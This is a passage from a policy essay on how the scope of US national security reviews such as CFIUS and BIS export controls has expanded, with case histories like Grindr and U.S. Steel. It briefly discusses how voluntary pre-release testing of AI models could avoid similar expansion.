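# Scope creep in national security technology review, and how AI model testing could avoid it

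## What is a national security review, and when has its scope crept?

In a national security review, a government examines a private deal, shipment or product for danger to the country, then decides whether it may go ahead and on what terms. The United States runs two large reviews that affect technology. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American companies and land. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. Both began with a narrow scope and now cover much of the technology economy. Testing artificial intelligence models before their release is a newer practice that now has a similar justification, and its scope could grow in the same way.

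### CFIUS

President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, and Congress enlarged it in a series of statutes, most recently in 2018. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. CFIUS lists its other members as the heads of the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the Office of the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Agriculture Secretary joins for deals that involve farmland or the food business. The Director of National Intelligence and the Labor Secretary are nonvoting members.

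The deals the committee has reviewed longest are mergers and takeovers that would give a foreigner control of an American company. It also reviews smaller foreign stakes in companies that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the stake gives the investor some inside access or influence. In addition, it reviews certain foreign purchases and leases of land, such as land next to a military base.

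Most reviews start because the companies ask for one. Clearance gives them a "safe harbor", which means the government gives up, with few exceptions, its right to reopen the deal. If nobody files, the committee can review the deal even after it closes. Filing is mandatory for some deals involving critical technologies and for some in which a foreign government has a large stake in the buyer. Under the regulations, the second requirement applies when the buyer acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive American business and a foreign government holds at least 49% of the votes in the buyer, as the law professors Eichensehr and Hwang explain in *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions*.

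A full filing starts a 45-day review. A 45-day investigation may follow, and then the President has 15 days to decide. Officials weigh the threat (whether the buyer has the intent and the means to do harm), the vulnerability (where the American business is exposed to that harm) and the consequences if the buyer exploited the vulnerability. If they find a risk that no other law deals with, they can negotiate a mitigation agreement, a set of conditions that the companies accept in return for clearance. The conditions might let only US citizens handle a product, or put a government-approved security officer inside the firm. Eichensehr and Hwang report that about 12% of the notices filed in 2020 ended in a mitigation agreement.

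Only the President can prohibit a deal. The statute requires the President to find "credible evidence" that the foreign buyer might impair national security, and to judge that other laws (apart from emergency economic powers) are inadequate. It bars courts from reviewing the decision to prohibit a deal on its merits. Presidents seldom need to make that decision, since companies that expect a refusal tend to withdraw.

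### BIS

A single official, an under secretary of Commerce, heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS); *BIS leadership and offices* lists Jeffrey Kessler in the post. The bureau's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Applying for a required licence has never been voluntary. An exporter must check the item, destination, customer and intended use against the rules, and get a licence before shipping if any of them requires one.

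The bureau can therefore refuse a particular sale and change what needs permission. According to the legal summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), ECRA covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The act also lets the bureau list foreign persons and end uses as threats to national security and foreign policy, and make such changes without inviting public comment first.

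Other departments have a say in this but do not make the final decision. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State and Defense had for months favoured putting a company called Megaspeed on a control list, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

BIS also has a broader stated purpose than CFIUS. The Department of Commerce's *Bureau of Industry and Security* page describes the bureau's mission as advancing "national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives". An export rule written partly to keep an American industry ahead therefore fits BIS's stated purpose, while a CFIUS decision made for the same reason would fall outside the committee's.

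### Testing AI models

Pre-release testing means giving evaluators a finished or nearly finished AI model to find out what dangerous things it can do before the public can use it. They might tell it to break into a computer network or ask it for help with a weapon, then report how far it got and whether its safeguards worked.

In the federal government, this work falls to a small centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Companies take part by choice. Executive Order 14409 singled out models with strong cyber capabilities, and some weeks later, in August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests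 for AI models’ hacking powers*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had released neither the document nor the measures it would use, so outsiders cannot check how narrow the framework is.

### Four dimensions of scope

Scope creep is the widening of a review's subjects, harms, triggers or remedies beyond its original stated purpose, whether or not a legislature approved the change. People ordinarily use the phrase as a criticism, but this definition doesn't assume the widening is bad, since a review may expand for good reasons.

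An invented case keeps the four apart. Suppose a country sets up an office to inspect foreign-built cranes in its ports for hidden transmitters.

The subjects of a review are the things, people or transactions it examines. They widen if, for example, inspectors who check some of the equipment on a dock for transmitters start checking the forklifts and vending machines there for transmitters too.

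The harms are the dangers that count against a subject. The list of harms grows if the office still inspects only cranes but starts marking a crane down because its low price threatens a domestic manufacturer.

The trigger is what brings a case under review, and its most important feature is whether the parties have a choice. At first, port operators invite the inspectors, but later a rule bars any new crane from lifting a container until the office has approved it.

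Remedies are the actions the office can take after a bad finding. An office that once sent the port a letter of advice may later set conditions on the crane's use, and eventually order the crane's removal.

A review's scope can expand along one of these lines while staying the same or even shrinking along others, as happened early on with CFIUS. Ford's order told it to review investments that might have major implications for "national interests", a very loose description of harm, but gave it no power to stop them. The 1988 statute narrowed the harm, at least on paper, to national security, but let the President block deals.

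### Three kinds of expansion

Complaints about creep often run together three things that call for different responses.

One way a review's scope can expand is by a legislative vote, as when Congress extended CFIUS to smaller investments and to land in 2018. The change was large but public and bipartisan. While the bill was pending, the think tank CNAS (2017) pointed out that it would preserve the committee's core purpose, unlike rival proposals to let foreigners invest only if their own countries were equally open to Americans. Critics of such an expansion disagree with the legislature's judgment and can take their objections to the legislature.

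Expansion by executive interpretation is less visible, because the statute stays the same while officials read it to reach further. In 2021 CFIUS asked for a filing on a Chinese private equity firm's planned purchase of Magnachip, a South Korean chipmaker. As Eichensehr and Hwang recount, Magnachip had no employees, tangible assets or sales operations in the United States, and did all its manufacturing and research abroad. The committee's claim to jurisdiction apparently rested on the company's Delaware incorporation, its Delaware subsidiary and its listing on the New York Stock Exchange. CFIUS gave no public explanation. It declined to clear the deal, and the companies abandoned it.

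The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can widen its own reach by rule because its statute delegates a great deal. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts shipments of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule covers remote use of chips that never go to China. It took effect on publication, with 60 days for comment afterwards. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a way around existing controls. That is a fair description, but the rule also extends the controls to new subjects, since data centres that could once buy chips without regard to who their tenants were must now investigate them.

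Diversion is the use of a security power for an end unrelated to security. Takiguchi, in *Economic Security as National Security*, lists several presidential decisions on CFIUS cases as questionable, including the one on U.S. Steel, which he places "amidst electoral politics". Diversion is the most serious of the three charges and the hardest to prove. Filings are confidential and the committee does not publish its reasons, so an outsider who suspects a political motive usually has only the timing and the surrounding speeches as evidence. Takiguchi writes of "suspected" overreach, and the public evidence supports little more than that.

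One kind of scope creep can also follow another, as when Congress writes into law a power that the executive branch has already adopted in practice. When CFIUS approved the French company Alcatel's purchase of Lucent in 2006, it reserved the right to reopen the case if the companies materially failed to keep their security agreement. Until then, firms had treated a clearance as final. A year later, Congress gave CFIUS a statutory power to reopen cases.

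### Creep, or keeping up?

Eichensehr and Hwang use the term "national security creep" for the recent expansion of security review and regulation of cross-border investment "to allow government intervention in more transactions than ever before". They cite the enlarged jurisdiction of CFIUS, the spread of similar committees to other countries with American encouragement, and new US limits on outbound investment, chiefly to China. They attribute these changes to governments merging economic security with national security. The Trump administration declared the two to be the same in its 2017 strategy, and the Biden administration repeated the claim in 2021.

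Their best-known example is Grindr, a dating app. A Chinese company had bought 60% of it, and in 2019 CFIUS made the company sell. Press reports attributed this to fear that the Chinese government could obtain intimate data about American officials. That fear was reasonable, but a committee that can find a security interest in a dating app can find one in many other businesses. Because CFIUS doesn't give reasons for its decisions, companies cannot easily learn which deals it will object to.

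Eichensehr and Hwang do not call the trend bad. They say that there is no agreement on what national security requires, that much of the record is secret, and that the rules are still changing.

The opposing view is that a review has to grow as threats change, or it fails at its original job. Tarbert, who had argued for the 2018 law before Congress as a Treasury official, makes this case in *Modernizing CFIUS* (2020). Under the old rules, he writes, some buyers kept their stakes just below the level of control to escape review, and others moved technology into joint ventures abroad. A foreigner could buy bare land beside a military base without review, but buying the same plot with a lemonade stand on it would have been subject to review. The military had also come to build on commercial inventions, so a Silicon Valley start-up could raise concerns as serious as a defence contractor's. The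 GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022) also calls it essential to modernise the committee's jurisdiction.

The gaps are convincing, but the statistics cited with them are less so. Tarbert reports that cases rose from fewer than 100 a year in 2009 and 2010 to nearly 240 in 2017, and that the share going on to a full investigation rose from about 4% in 2007 to about 70% in 2017. He takes the larger share as a sign that cases had become more complex, but it would also have grown if the committee had become more suspicious. The GW commentary cites a 763% rise in short-form filings between 2018 and 2021, but the starting number was 19, and the short form was created by the 2018 law.

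The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Tarbert wants reviews to cover more subjects but not more kinds of harm. He warns against using CFIUS for trade and other non-defence goals, partly because an economic test would invite every industry to lobby for its own protection, and he says the 2018 law kept those goals out. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* instead describes the recent changes as bringing in "a broader focus on the economic implications" of individual deals. The main question is whether the term "national security" limits what a review can consider. Eichensehr and Hwang note that the US intelligence community's 2022 threat assessment covered health, climate change and migration alongside Russia and China. If the term can cover that much, the range of harms under review may grow even when a legislature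 leaves the statute's wording unchanged.

AI testing is at an early point on all four dimensions. It covers few models and focuses mainly on hacking, companies volunteer, and the centre produces findings rather than prohibitions. The record of the two older systems is an imperfect guide to confining this one. CFIUS needs a foreign investor and BIS needs an export (or something the law treats as one), and those requirements keep most ordinary American business outside their reach, however loosely officials interpret "security". Testing an American company's model before its release to Americans has no such requirement, so its limits will have to come from somewhere else, most obviously from the definition of the harm.

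## How did CFIUS come to review so many kinds of investment?

CFIUS started in 1975 as a committee that studied foreign investment but had no power to block it. Congress rewrote its powers in 1988, 1992, 2007 and 2018, usually after a particular foreign purchase caused alarm. Presidents have also added to the risks it considers and the conditions it imposes, without new legislation.

### From monitoring to a veto

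In the early 1970s oil-exporting countries put much of their new wealth into American shares and bonds, and some people suspected political motives. President Ford created the committee partly to head off legislation. According to a Treasury memorandum quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the aim was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". The committee met only ten times in its first five years. Pressure to add economic harms to its work had begun by 1979, when one critic complained to Congress that it dealt with political questions and never asked whether foreign investment was good for the economy.

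During the 1980s the Defense Department brought most of the cases, but it had to find leverage outside the committee. When a Japanese firm tried to buy an American maker of specialty steel in 1983, the department classified the American company's metals, which were used in military aircraft, and the bidder withdrew. Two years later another Japanese company bought a maker of military ball bearings after agreeing to keep production in the United States, a promise that was in effect an early mitigation agreement.

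A bid in a more commercial industry moved Congress to act. In 1986 the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu offered to buy most of Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneering California chipmaker. The French-controlled oil services company Schlumberger already owned Fairchild, so the sale would not have taken it out of American hands. Officials at Commerce and Defense still objected, in the middle of a trade dispute with Japan over chips, and Fujitsu gave up in 1987. If Fujitsu had persisted, the President would have had to declare a national emergency to stop the sale, unless regulators could show that it broke another law, such as antitrust law.

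The Exon-Florio amendment filled that gap in 1988. An early draft covered investments that affected the "national security and essential commerce" of the United States. Almost any large company could claim a part in essential commerce. The Reagan administration objected that including "essential commerce" would add a strong economic element to what had been a military concept, and Reagan vetoed the first version of the surrounding trade bill partly for this reason. Congress removed the phrase and cut back the list of factors for the President to consider.

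The amendment greatly expanded the government's remedies by letting the President block a deal, but a proposal to widen the range of harms that could justify action failed. The executive branch opposed that proposal, even though it would have gained the extra power. But Congress left "national security" undefined, so later administrations could decide what it meant.

The first President Bush used the new power in 1990, when he ordered a Chinese state aerospace company to sell MAMCO, a Seattle maker of aircraft parts. The concern was narrowly that the buyer might get technology through MAMCO that would otherwise have required an export licence. Filing stayed voluntary under Treasury's 1991 rules, but a deal that nobody filed remained open to a forced sale indefinitely, so firms mostly filed.

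The next change followed an attempt by Thomson-CSF, a French state-controlled company, to buy the missile business of the American firm LTV. Senator Robert Byrd's 1992 amendment required a full investigation, the second stage of a review, if the buyer was acting for a foreign government and the purchase could affect national security. This widened the grounds for an investigation but not for the initial review. CFIUS also read the amendment narrowly. Officials reasoned that if the initial review found no danger, the purchase could not affect national security and the law did not require an investigation.

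### The ports dispute and the 2007 act

Many members of Congress learned only in 2006 that CFIUS did not read the Byrd amendment as making investigations compulsory. Dubai Ports World, which the government of Dubai controlled, was buying the British firm P&O, which had commercial operations at six American ports. CFIUS cleared the purchase within its first 30-day stage, without an investigation. Members who believed the amendment required one were furious, and they introduced more than 25 bills on foreign investment. Dubai Ports World sold the American operations to a New York asset manager with no experience running ports.

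The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 (FINSA) wrote CFIUS itself into statute and lengthened the list of factors. It added homeland security and critical infrastructure to the committee's concerns, so more kinds of harm and more kinds of business were likely to attract attention. Congress took much of its definition of critical infrastructure from the Patriot Act of 2001, which covers systems whose loss would badly damage security, "national economic security" or public health. FINSA kept only the damage to national security, so Congress again left an economic test out of the text. Even so, the government's general list of critical infrastructure sectors now includes commercial facilities, financial services, and food and agriculture.

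FINSA also made CFIUS more accountable. Senior officials had to certify to Congress that a cleared deal left no unresolved security concern, and Congress got annual reports and, on request, confidential briefings. But the members who were angry about the ports had wanted tougher reviews, and the new duties encouraged caution, because officials who personally certified a deal as safe risked more by approving a bad deal than by delaying a good one.

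### The 2018 act

By 2017 the main worry in Congress was Chinese investment in American technology. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) expanded what CFIUS could review and what could trigger a review more than any earlier law had.

Before the act, CFIUS could review a purchase only if it might give a foreigner control of the business. The act let CFIUS also review smaller stakes, with no minimum size, in technology, infrastructure and data companies. Passive stakes remain outside review, so a stake counts only if it gives the investor access to technical information that is not public, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a role in important decisions beyond voting its shares.

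The law defines critical technologies mostly by reference to other agencies' lists, including the Commerce Department's export control list. When the department adds a product to that list for certain security reasons, CFIUS can also review minority investments in the companies that make it. The range of investments CFIUS reviews can therefore grow because of a rule that another agency wrote for another purpose.

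The 2020 land rules covered property at certain airports and seaports and near about 190 military installations. The zone ended at one mile for some bases and reached as far as 100 miles for others. Treasury has since added dozens of bases. Land deals make up little of the committee's work. They produced seven full notices and seven short declarations out of 347 filings in 2025, according to CFIUS's annual report for that year.

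FIRRMA also made some filings mandatory for the first time. This was a large change in principle, but the parties identified only 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 as mandatory.

The act required Treasury to confine the new powers over minority stakes and land to certain categories of foreign investor, and in 2020 Treasury exempted qualifying investors from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. It also expected the rules on minority stakes to affect fewer than 1% of small American businesses. None of these limits applies to takeovers, which CFIUS can review in any industry and by a buyer from any country.

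### Grindr and personal data

CFIUS forced Beijing Kunlun, a Chinese games company, to sell Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men. Kunlun had paid $93 million for its first stake in 2016 and bought the rest by early 2018, without filing either purchase with CFIUS. The app held users' locations, messages and photographs, and in some cases their HIV status. According to press reports in 2019, engineers in Beijing had access to the user database for a period.

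CFIUS told Kunlun that its ownership of Grindr was a security risk, and in May 2019 the company agreed to sell the app by June 2020. Until then, it promised to keep Grindr's headquarters in the United States and sensitive data out of China. Kunlun sold Grindr to a group of investors in 2020 for about $600 million, far more than it had paid.

The committee did not publish its argument, but its usual three-part test suggests how it would go. The threat would be that the Chinese government could compel a company in Beijing to hand over data. The vulnerability would be the intimate data itself, which covered millions of people, including some who worked for the American government or armed forces. The consequence would be blackmail, or a map of where government and military personnel lived and worked. The test does not require evidence that the Chinese government obtained the data, and no such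 evidence is public.

CFIUS did not need the 2018 act, FIRRMA, to review Kunlun's purchase of Grindr, because Kunlun had bought control of an American company and takeovers had been reviewable since 1988. But the list of harms had changed. A dating app made nothing for the military and owned no infrastructure, and thirty years earlier it would have been hard to explain why its owner's nationality mattered. In FIRRMA, Congress had said that the committee could consider whether a deal would expose Americans' personal data to a foreign government that might exploit it.

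The 2020 rules then tried to define the limits of this harm. For minority stakes, data counts as sensitive if it falls into one of ten categories, including health, financial and location data, and the company either tailors its services to sensitive groups such as government staff or holds, or aims to hold, data on more than a million people. Genetic information counts even if the company meets neither condition. The Congressional Research Service points out that these thresholds do not restrict reviews of takeovers. They would therefore not have exempted Kunlun's purchase of Grindr from review, even if Grindr had been a tenth of its size.

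The sale also blocked only one way to get the data. Commercial brokers were selling location data from phone apps at the time, and a foreign intelligence service could have bought it through a front company. CFIUS can act only on ownership, so it tends to treat ownership as the problem. The same concern about data later drove the government's long dispute with TikTok.

### The 2022 order

In Executive Order 14083 of September 2022, President Biden told CFIUS to pay attention to five areas: supply chains, American technological leadership, a series of foreign investments in one industry, cybersecurity and sensitive data. The order did not expand the range of deals that CFIUS may review. Some of the five areas were already in the statute or in FIRRMA's list of suggested factors. Biden elaborated on them, naming artificial intelligence, microelectronics, climate adaptation technology and parts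 of farming that matter for food security.

The executive branch made this expansion by interpreting the statute, which is easy to do because the statute's list of factors ends with any other factor that the President or the committee considers appropriate. A President can therefore add any harm to the list, provided that someone can connect it to national security. Of the items in the order, technological leadership comes closest to the "essential commerce" that Congress deleted in 1988, because a country can lose its lead through ordinary competition. The order ties leadership to areas that affect national security, but there are now many such areas.

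### The caseload since 2016

CFIUS's caseload has not risen steadily as its remit has widened. The figures below come from its report for 2025. Declarations are short-form filings, which were available only for a limited range of deals before 2020.

| Year | Full notices | Investigations | Share of notices investigated | Declarations | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | 79 | 46% | – | 1 |
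| 2017 | 237 | 172 | 73% | – | 1 |
| 2018 | 229 | 158 | 69% | 20 | 1 |
| 2019 | 231 | 113 | 49% | 94 | 1 |
| 2020 | 187 | 88 | 47% | 126 | 1 |
| 2021 | 272 | 130 | 48% | 164 | 0 |
| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 57% | 154 | 0 |
| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 55% | 109 | 0 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 56% | 116 | 2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 55% | 140 | 2 |

Filings of both kinds together peaked at 440 in 2022 and have since fallen by about a fifth. The share of notices that went to a full investigation also dropped after 2018, probably partly because FIRRMA lengthened the first stage from 30 to 45 days, which let officials finish more cases without a full investigation. The 30-day deadline may also explain part of the earlier rise in that share, which Tarbert put down to more complex cases.

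The totals also count some deals twice. Companies withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, usually to gain time to consider the conditions that CFIUS wanted. Chinese investors filed the most notices that year, 33, but China is not among the top three countries when CFIUS counts each deal once. This suggests that Chinese buyers more often have to withdraw and refile.

Mitigation is a better measure of how much the committee intervenes. Conditions of some kind applied to about 12% of notices in 2020 and about 18% in 2022. In 2025 the share was again about 12%, or 25 notices, of which CFIUS cleared only 15 with a mitigation agreement. The law firm Pillsbury attributes the lower 2025 figures partly to lapses in government funding, which paused case deadlines for more than 120 days in total, and notes that they also fit the administration's policy. Obligations still accumulate, because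 many agreements remain in force for a long time. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. It made 40 site visits that year to check on them, down from the 79 that the law firm Wiley Rein reports for 2024.

Outright refusals are rare but became somewhat more common. Seven notices in 2025 ended with companies abandoning the deal because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or the companies rejected those it proposed. Clifford Chance (2026) suggests that a rise in sensitive filings may explain why CFIUS effectively blocked more deals.

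The range of businesses that file with CFIUS is perhaps more informative than the number of filings. Recent filings involve a child care company, a vegetable or melon farm, a bakery or tortilla maker and a clothing retailer. They show that lawyers for a very wide range of companies now think it is worth filing. They do not show that CFIUS saw a danger in any of these businesses, because some companies file only to get the safe harbour, and an ordinary business may be next to a sensitive military base.

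### The 2025 investment policy

In a February 2025 memorandum, the America First Investment Policy, President Trump told agencies to ease reviews for some investors and tighten them for others. Investors from allied countries would get a fast track if they limited their ties to China and other adversaries. Treasury began with a pilot, the Known Investor programme, in which investors supply detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file.

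The policy sought tighter limits on Chinese investors. It listed technology, critical infrastructure, health care, farming, energy and raw materials among the sectors to protect from them. It also called for more authority over "greenfield" investments, in which a foreigner builds a new business instead of buying one. The committee has mostly lacked authority over these, since there is no American company to take over.

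The policy therefore makes review less burdensome in practice for one group of countries and proposes new subjects of review for another. Officials were also to stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements and to prefer concrete steps that a company could complete by a set date. Four months later, the same administration signed a mitigation agreement whose most unusual condition has no end date.

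### U.S. Steel and the golden share

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. The companies filed with CFIUS in March 2024. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale. U.S. Steel was based in Pennsylvania, a state that could decide that year's presidential election, and both Biden and Trump promised to stop the sale.

CFIUS referred the case to Biden on 23 December 2024, and he prohibited the purchase of U.S. Steel on 3 January 2025. His *Statement on the President's Order* (Biden, 2025) called a "domestically owned and operated" steel industry an essential national security priority. That reasoning treats foreign ownership itself as the harm, so it would rule out any foreign buyer, even one from a treaty ally such as Japan. AIST's *Biden Blocks U.S. Steel Sale* quotes the companies' reply that Biden had shown no credible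 evidence of a security problem and had manipulated the process for political ends. They also sued for a new review, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2025).

Trump ordered a new review in April, and on 13 June he allowed the sale. In his order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, he reaffirmed the statutory finding that Biden had used to prohibit the sale in January, that there was credible evidence the buyers might take action that threatened national security. But he also found that a security agreement on the government's terms could deal with the threat.

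The agreement committed the buyers to about $11 billion of new investment by 2028, as U.S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025) records. It also gave the government a "golden share", a single share that carries special rights instead of a normal slice of the profits. The holder can appoint one director. U.S. Steel also needs written consent to do any of the following, according to an account of its securities filings in PublicSource:

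- cut the promised investment
- change its name or move its headquarters
- close or idle plants
- move production or jobs abroad
- buy competing American businesses
- take certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign supplies

While Trump is President, the consent must come from him or someone he chooses, and the company's charter mentions him by name. Under any other President, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was President, but that contradicts the wording. Two people told The Spokesman-Review that Nippon had wanted the government's influence to expire, perhaps after three or four years, but that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's team insisted that it last forever.

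Parts of this have precedents. CFIUS has long placed approved directors on boards, and its standard conditions include guarantees of supply to the government and consultation before certain business decisions. In 1985, the buyer of the ball-bearing maker promised to keep production in the United States. But the share was new. A lawyer who spoke to S&P Global knew of no earlier case in which a company had issued stock to the government in this way. The list of decisions is also much longer than any military customer would need, and it covers all of a large commercial manufacturer.

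In September 2025, U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois but keep the roughly 800 workers there on full pay. Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, and U.S. Steel reversed the decision. This account comes from the White House, as reported in the Associated Press's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision* (2025). The company declined to discuss it. The agreement's protections expire in 2027 for Granite City and in 2035 for the company's other plants.

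There is a security case for such a power. The first factors in the CFIUS statute concern the domestic production needed for national defence and how foreign control affects it. In a slump, a Japanese owner might close American mills before its mills in Japan. A promise to keep the American mills open addresses that risk more directly than a ban on the purchase, and it allows investment that a ban would prevent.

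Granite City fits this case poorly. The plant makes sheet steel for construction, containers, pipes and cars. U.S. Steel idled one of the plant's blast furnaces in 2019 and the last working one in 2023, when the company was still American-owned and needed nobody's consent. CFIUS may address only risks that arise from the foreign purchase, and the plant's decline began well before that purchase. The intervention looks more like industrial policy for one town, carried out with a power that the government got through a security review. Security may also have been a motive, but the public record contains no finding that defence production depended on Granite City.

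The arrangement has since become part of how the company is normally run. In a November 2025 letter, Trump (2025) wrote that national security depended on the continued operation of U.S. Steel and its plants. He gave the consent powers to a Commerce under secretary and appointed another Commerce official to the board. According to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), by September 2026 the agreement was complicating the steelworkers' union's contract talks with both U.S. Steel and Cleveland-Cliffs, an American competitor that had no part in the foreign purchase.

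The U.S. Steel case expanded remedies more than it expanded the other three dimensions. CFIUS reviews had once ended in approval, rejection or a set of security precautions, but this one ended with the government having a lasting say over business decisions. Anil Khurana, a business scholar at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2025) that the definition of national security had expanded to include "national economic security". Congress refused to write a similar expansion into law in 1988 and has not voted for one since.

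### American money going abroad

CFIUS reviews only foreign investment coming into the United States. An early draft of the 2018 act would also have let it review some joint ventures through which American companies passed technology to foreign partners. Business groups objected, and Congress left such transfers to export controls.

Five years later, in August 2023, Biden used emergency economic powers to order a separate programme to review outbound investment. Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025 and cover American investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or artificial intelligence. The main concern is the expertise and contacts that American investors bring, since China could find the money elsewhere.

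The rules ban some investments and require investors to report others. Investors must work out which rule applies, because Treasury does not review these deals one by one. For AI, the answer depends partly on how much computation was used to train the model. Americans may not invest in a covered Chinese developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train, or 10^24 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Above 10^23 operations, they must report the investment. Models built for certain military, intelligence or surveillance uses face tighter rules. These thresholds are much more precise than anything in the CFIUS statute, and investors can apply them without guessing what officials consider a threat. But a fixed number can go out of date quickly as developers learn to train capable models with less computation.

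Trump's 2025 policy proposed adding more sectors to the outbound programme, including biotechnology and aerospace. In December 2025, less than two and a half years after the order that created the programme, Congress put it into statute through the annual defence bill. The bill added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and extended the programme to several other countries, including Russia and Iran. The programme included prohibitions from the start, whereas CFIUS had existed for 13 years before a President could use its findings to block a deal.

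## What has limited CFIUS?

CFIUS can review a deal only if it involves a foreign investor, which has kept most American business out of the committee's reach. Its other limits have mostly affected how and when it acts. Courts have made the government share its unclassified evidence with a company, but none has overturned a President's finding that a deal threatened national security.

### A foreign investor

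CFIUS can review a deal only if it involves a foreign investor, and at least one company has escaped its authority by becoming American. In 2017 Broadcom, a chipmaker then based in Singapore, bid for its American rival Qualcomm. While CFIUS examined the bid, Broadcom hurried to move its legal home to the United States, which would have put the purchase beyond the committee's authority. President Trump prohibited the bid in March 2018, before the move was complete. Broadcom completed the move the next month, and later that year it bought CA Technologies, an American software firm, for about $19 billion without needing CFIUS's approval.

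A foreign owner cannot avoid review just by buying through an American company. Ralls, a wind-farm company that later took CFIUS to court, was a Delaware corporation based in Georgia, but its two owners were Chinese citizens. Officials can also interpret "American business" broadly, as they did with the South Korean chipmaker Magnachip.

### Deadlines

The statutory deadlines, which normally total 105 days for a case that reaches the President, prevent officials from blocking a deal through delay. But the deadlines restart when companies withdraw and refile, which they often do because CFIUS would otherwise recommend against the deal. CFIUS spent nine months on the U.S. Steel case.

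If nobody files a deal with CFIUS, there is no time limit for reviewing it. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, bought the app Musical.ly in 2017, and Trump ordered it to undo the purchase almost three years later.

Short deadlines also make it hard to challenge CFIUS in court, because the President may replace the committee's order before a judge can rule on it. In *CFIUS Gone Wild*, a student article in a Georgetown law journal, McCusker (2025) therefore argues for longer reviews, which would give companies more time to talk to officials and to sue. But longer reviews would delay every company that files, and most of them don't want to sue.

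### Protection for cleared deals

The safe harbour that companies get with clearance appears to work. Presidents have ordered companies to undo only purchases that CFIUS had never cleared, such as those by Ralls and ByteDance.

The safe harbour covers only approvals, so Trump was free to reopen Biden's prohibition of the U.S. Steel purchase.

### The finding that other laws are inadequate

In principle, this required finding makes the CFIUS power a last resort. For example, if an export licence requirement would deal with the danger, the government should rely on that instead.

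In practice, the President alone judges whether other laws are good enough. President Obama's order against Ralls repeated the statutory wording without naming any other law he had considered. The first President Bush ordered the sale of MAMCO even though export controls already covered its technology. No President is publicly known to have let a deal proceed because another law was good enough, though officials may have settled some cases on that ground at an earlier stage.

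### Confidentiality and reports to Congress

Confidentiality lets companies file without exposing their secrets to competitors, but it does little to limit the committee's scope. CFIUS does not even confirm that a deal is under review, as Eichensehr and Hwang note, so outsiders cannot see whether officials have started considering new kinds of harm.

Congress sees more than the public does, through the reports and briefings that the 2007 act requires. Companies withdrew 57 of their 233 notices in 2023, according to public figures that McCusker cites. They abandoned 14 of those deals, either for commercial reasons or because they and CFIUS could not agree on conditions. The figures do not show what danger officials saw in any of the 14.

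McCusker supports an old proposal for twice-yearly reports with more detail about each deal. These reports would make scope creep easier to detect, but Congress might not try to stop it. Congress's best-known intervention in a CFIUS case, the 2006 dispute over Dubai Ports World, forced a sale that CFIUS had thought unnecessary.

### Ralls and the bar on judicial review

Under the CFIUS statute, the President's decision to prohibit a deal and the findings behind it "shall not be subject to judicial review". The leading case on the scope of this bar is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

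In March 2012 Ralls bought four companies that held the land rights, permits and power contracts for planned wind farms in Oregon. Ralls's owners were executives of the Chinese manufacturer Sany who wanted to demonstrate Sany's turbines to American customers. The seller was a Greek company, according to *CFIUS* (Martin, 2015).

One site lay inside airspace that the Navy restricted for training and bombing practice, and the other three were within seven miles of it. Ralls moved the first site at the Navy's request, but the new location was still inside the restricted airspace. Ralls said that dozens or even hundreds of foreign-made, foreign-owned turbines were in or near another part of the airspace. The government's lawyers conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood nearby.

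Ralls filed with CFIUS in June, after the purchase had closed. It answered officials' questions and gave them a presentation, but said they never explained their concerns. In July the committee ordered Ralls to stop work, clear the sites and stay away from them. In August it also barred Ralls from selling the companies until Ralls had removed everything from the sites, including concrete foundations. Obama prohibited the purchase on 28 September and gave Ralls 90 days to sell. Neither he nor CFIUS showed Ralls the evidence.

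Ralls sued. A district judge held that the statute barred its claims that Obama had exceeded his powers and denied the company equal protection. The judge later dismissed its remaining claim, that the government had taken its property without due process. In the judge's view, Ralls had known that a President might block the purchase and had passed up the chance to request a review before buying.

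The appeals court reversed that decision in three steps:

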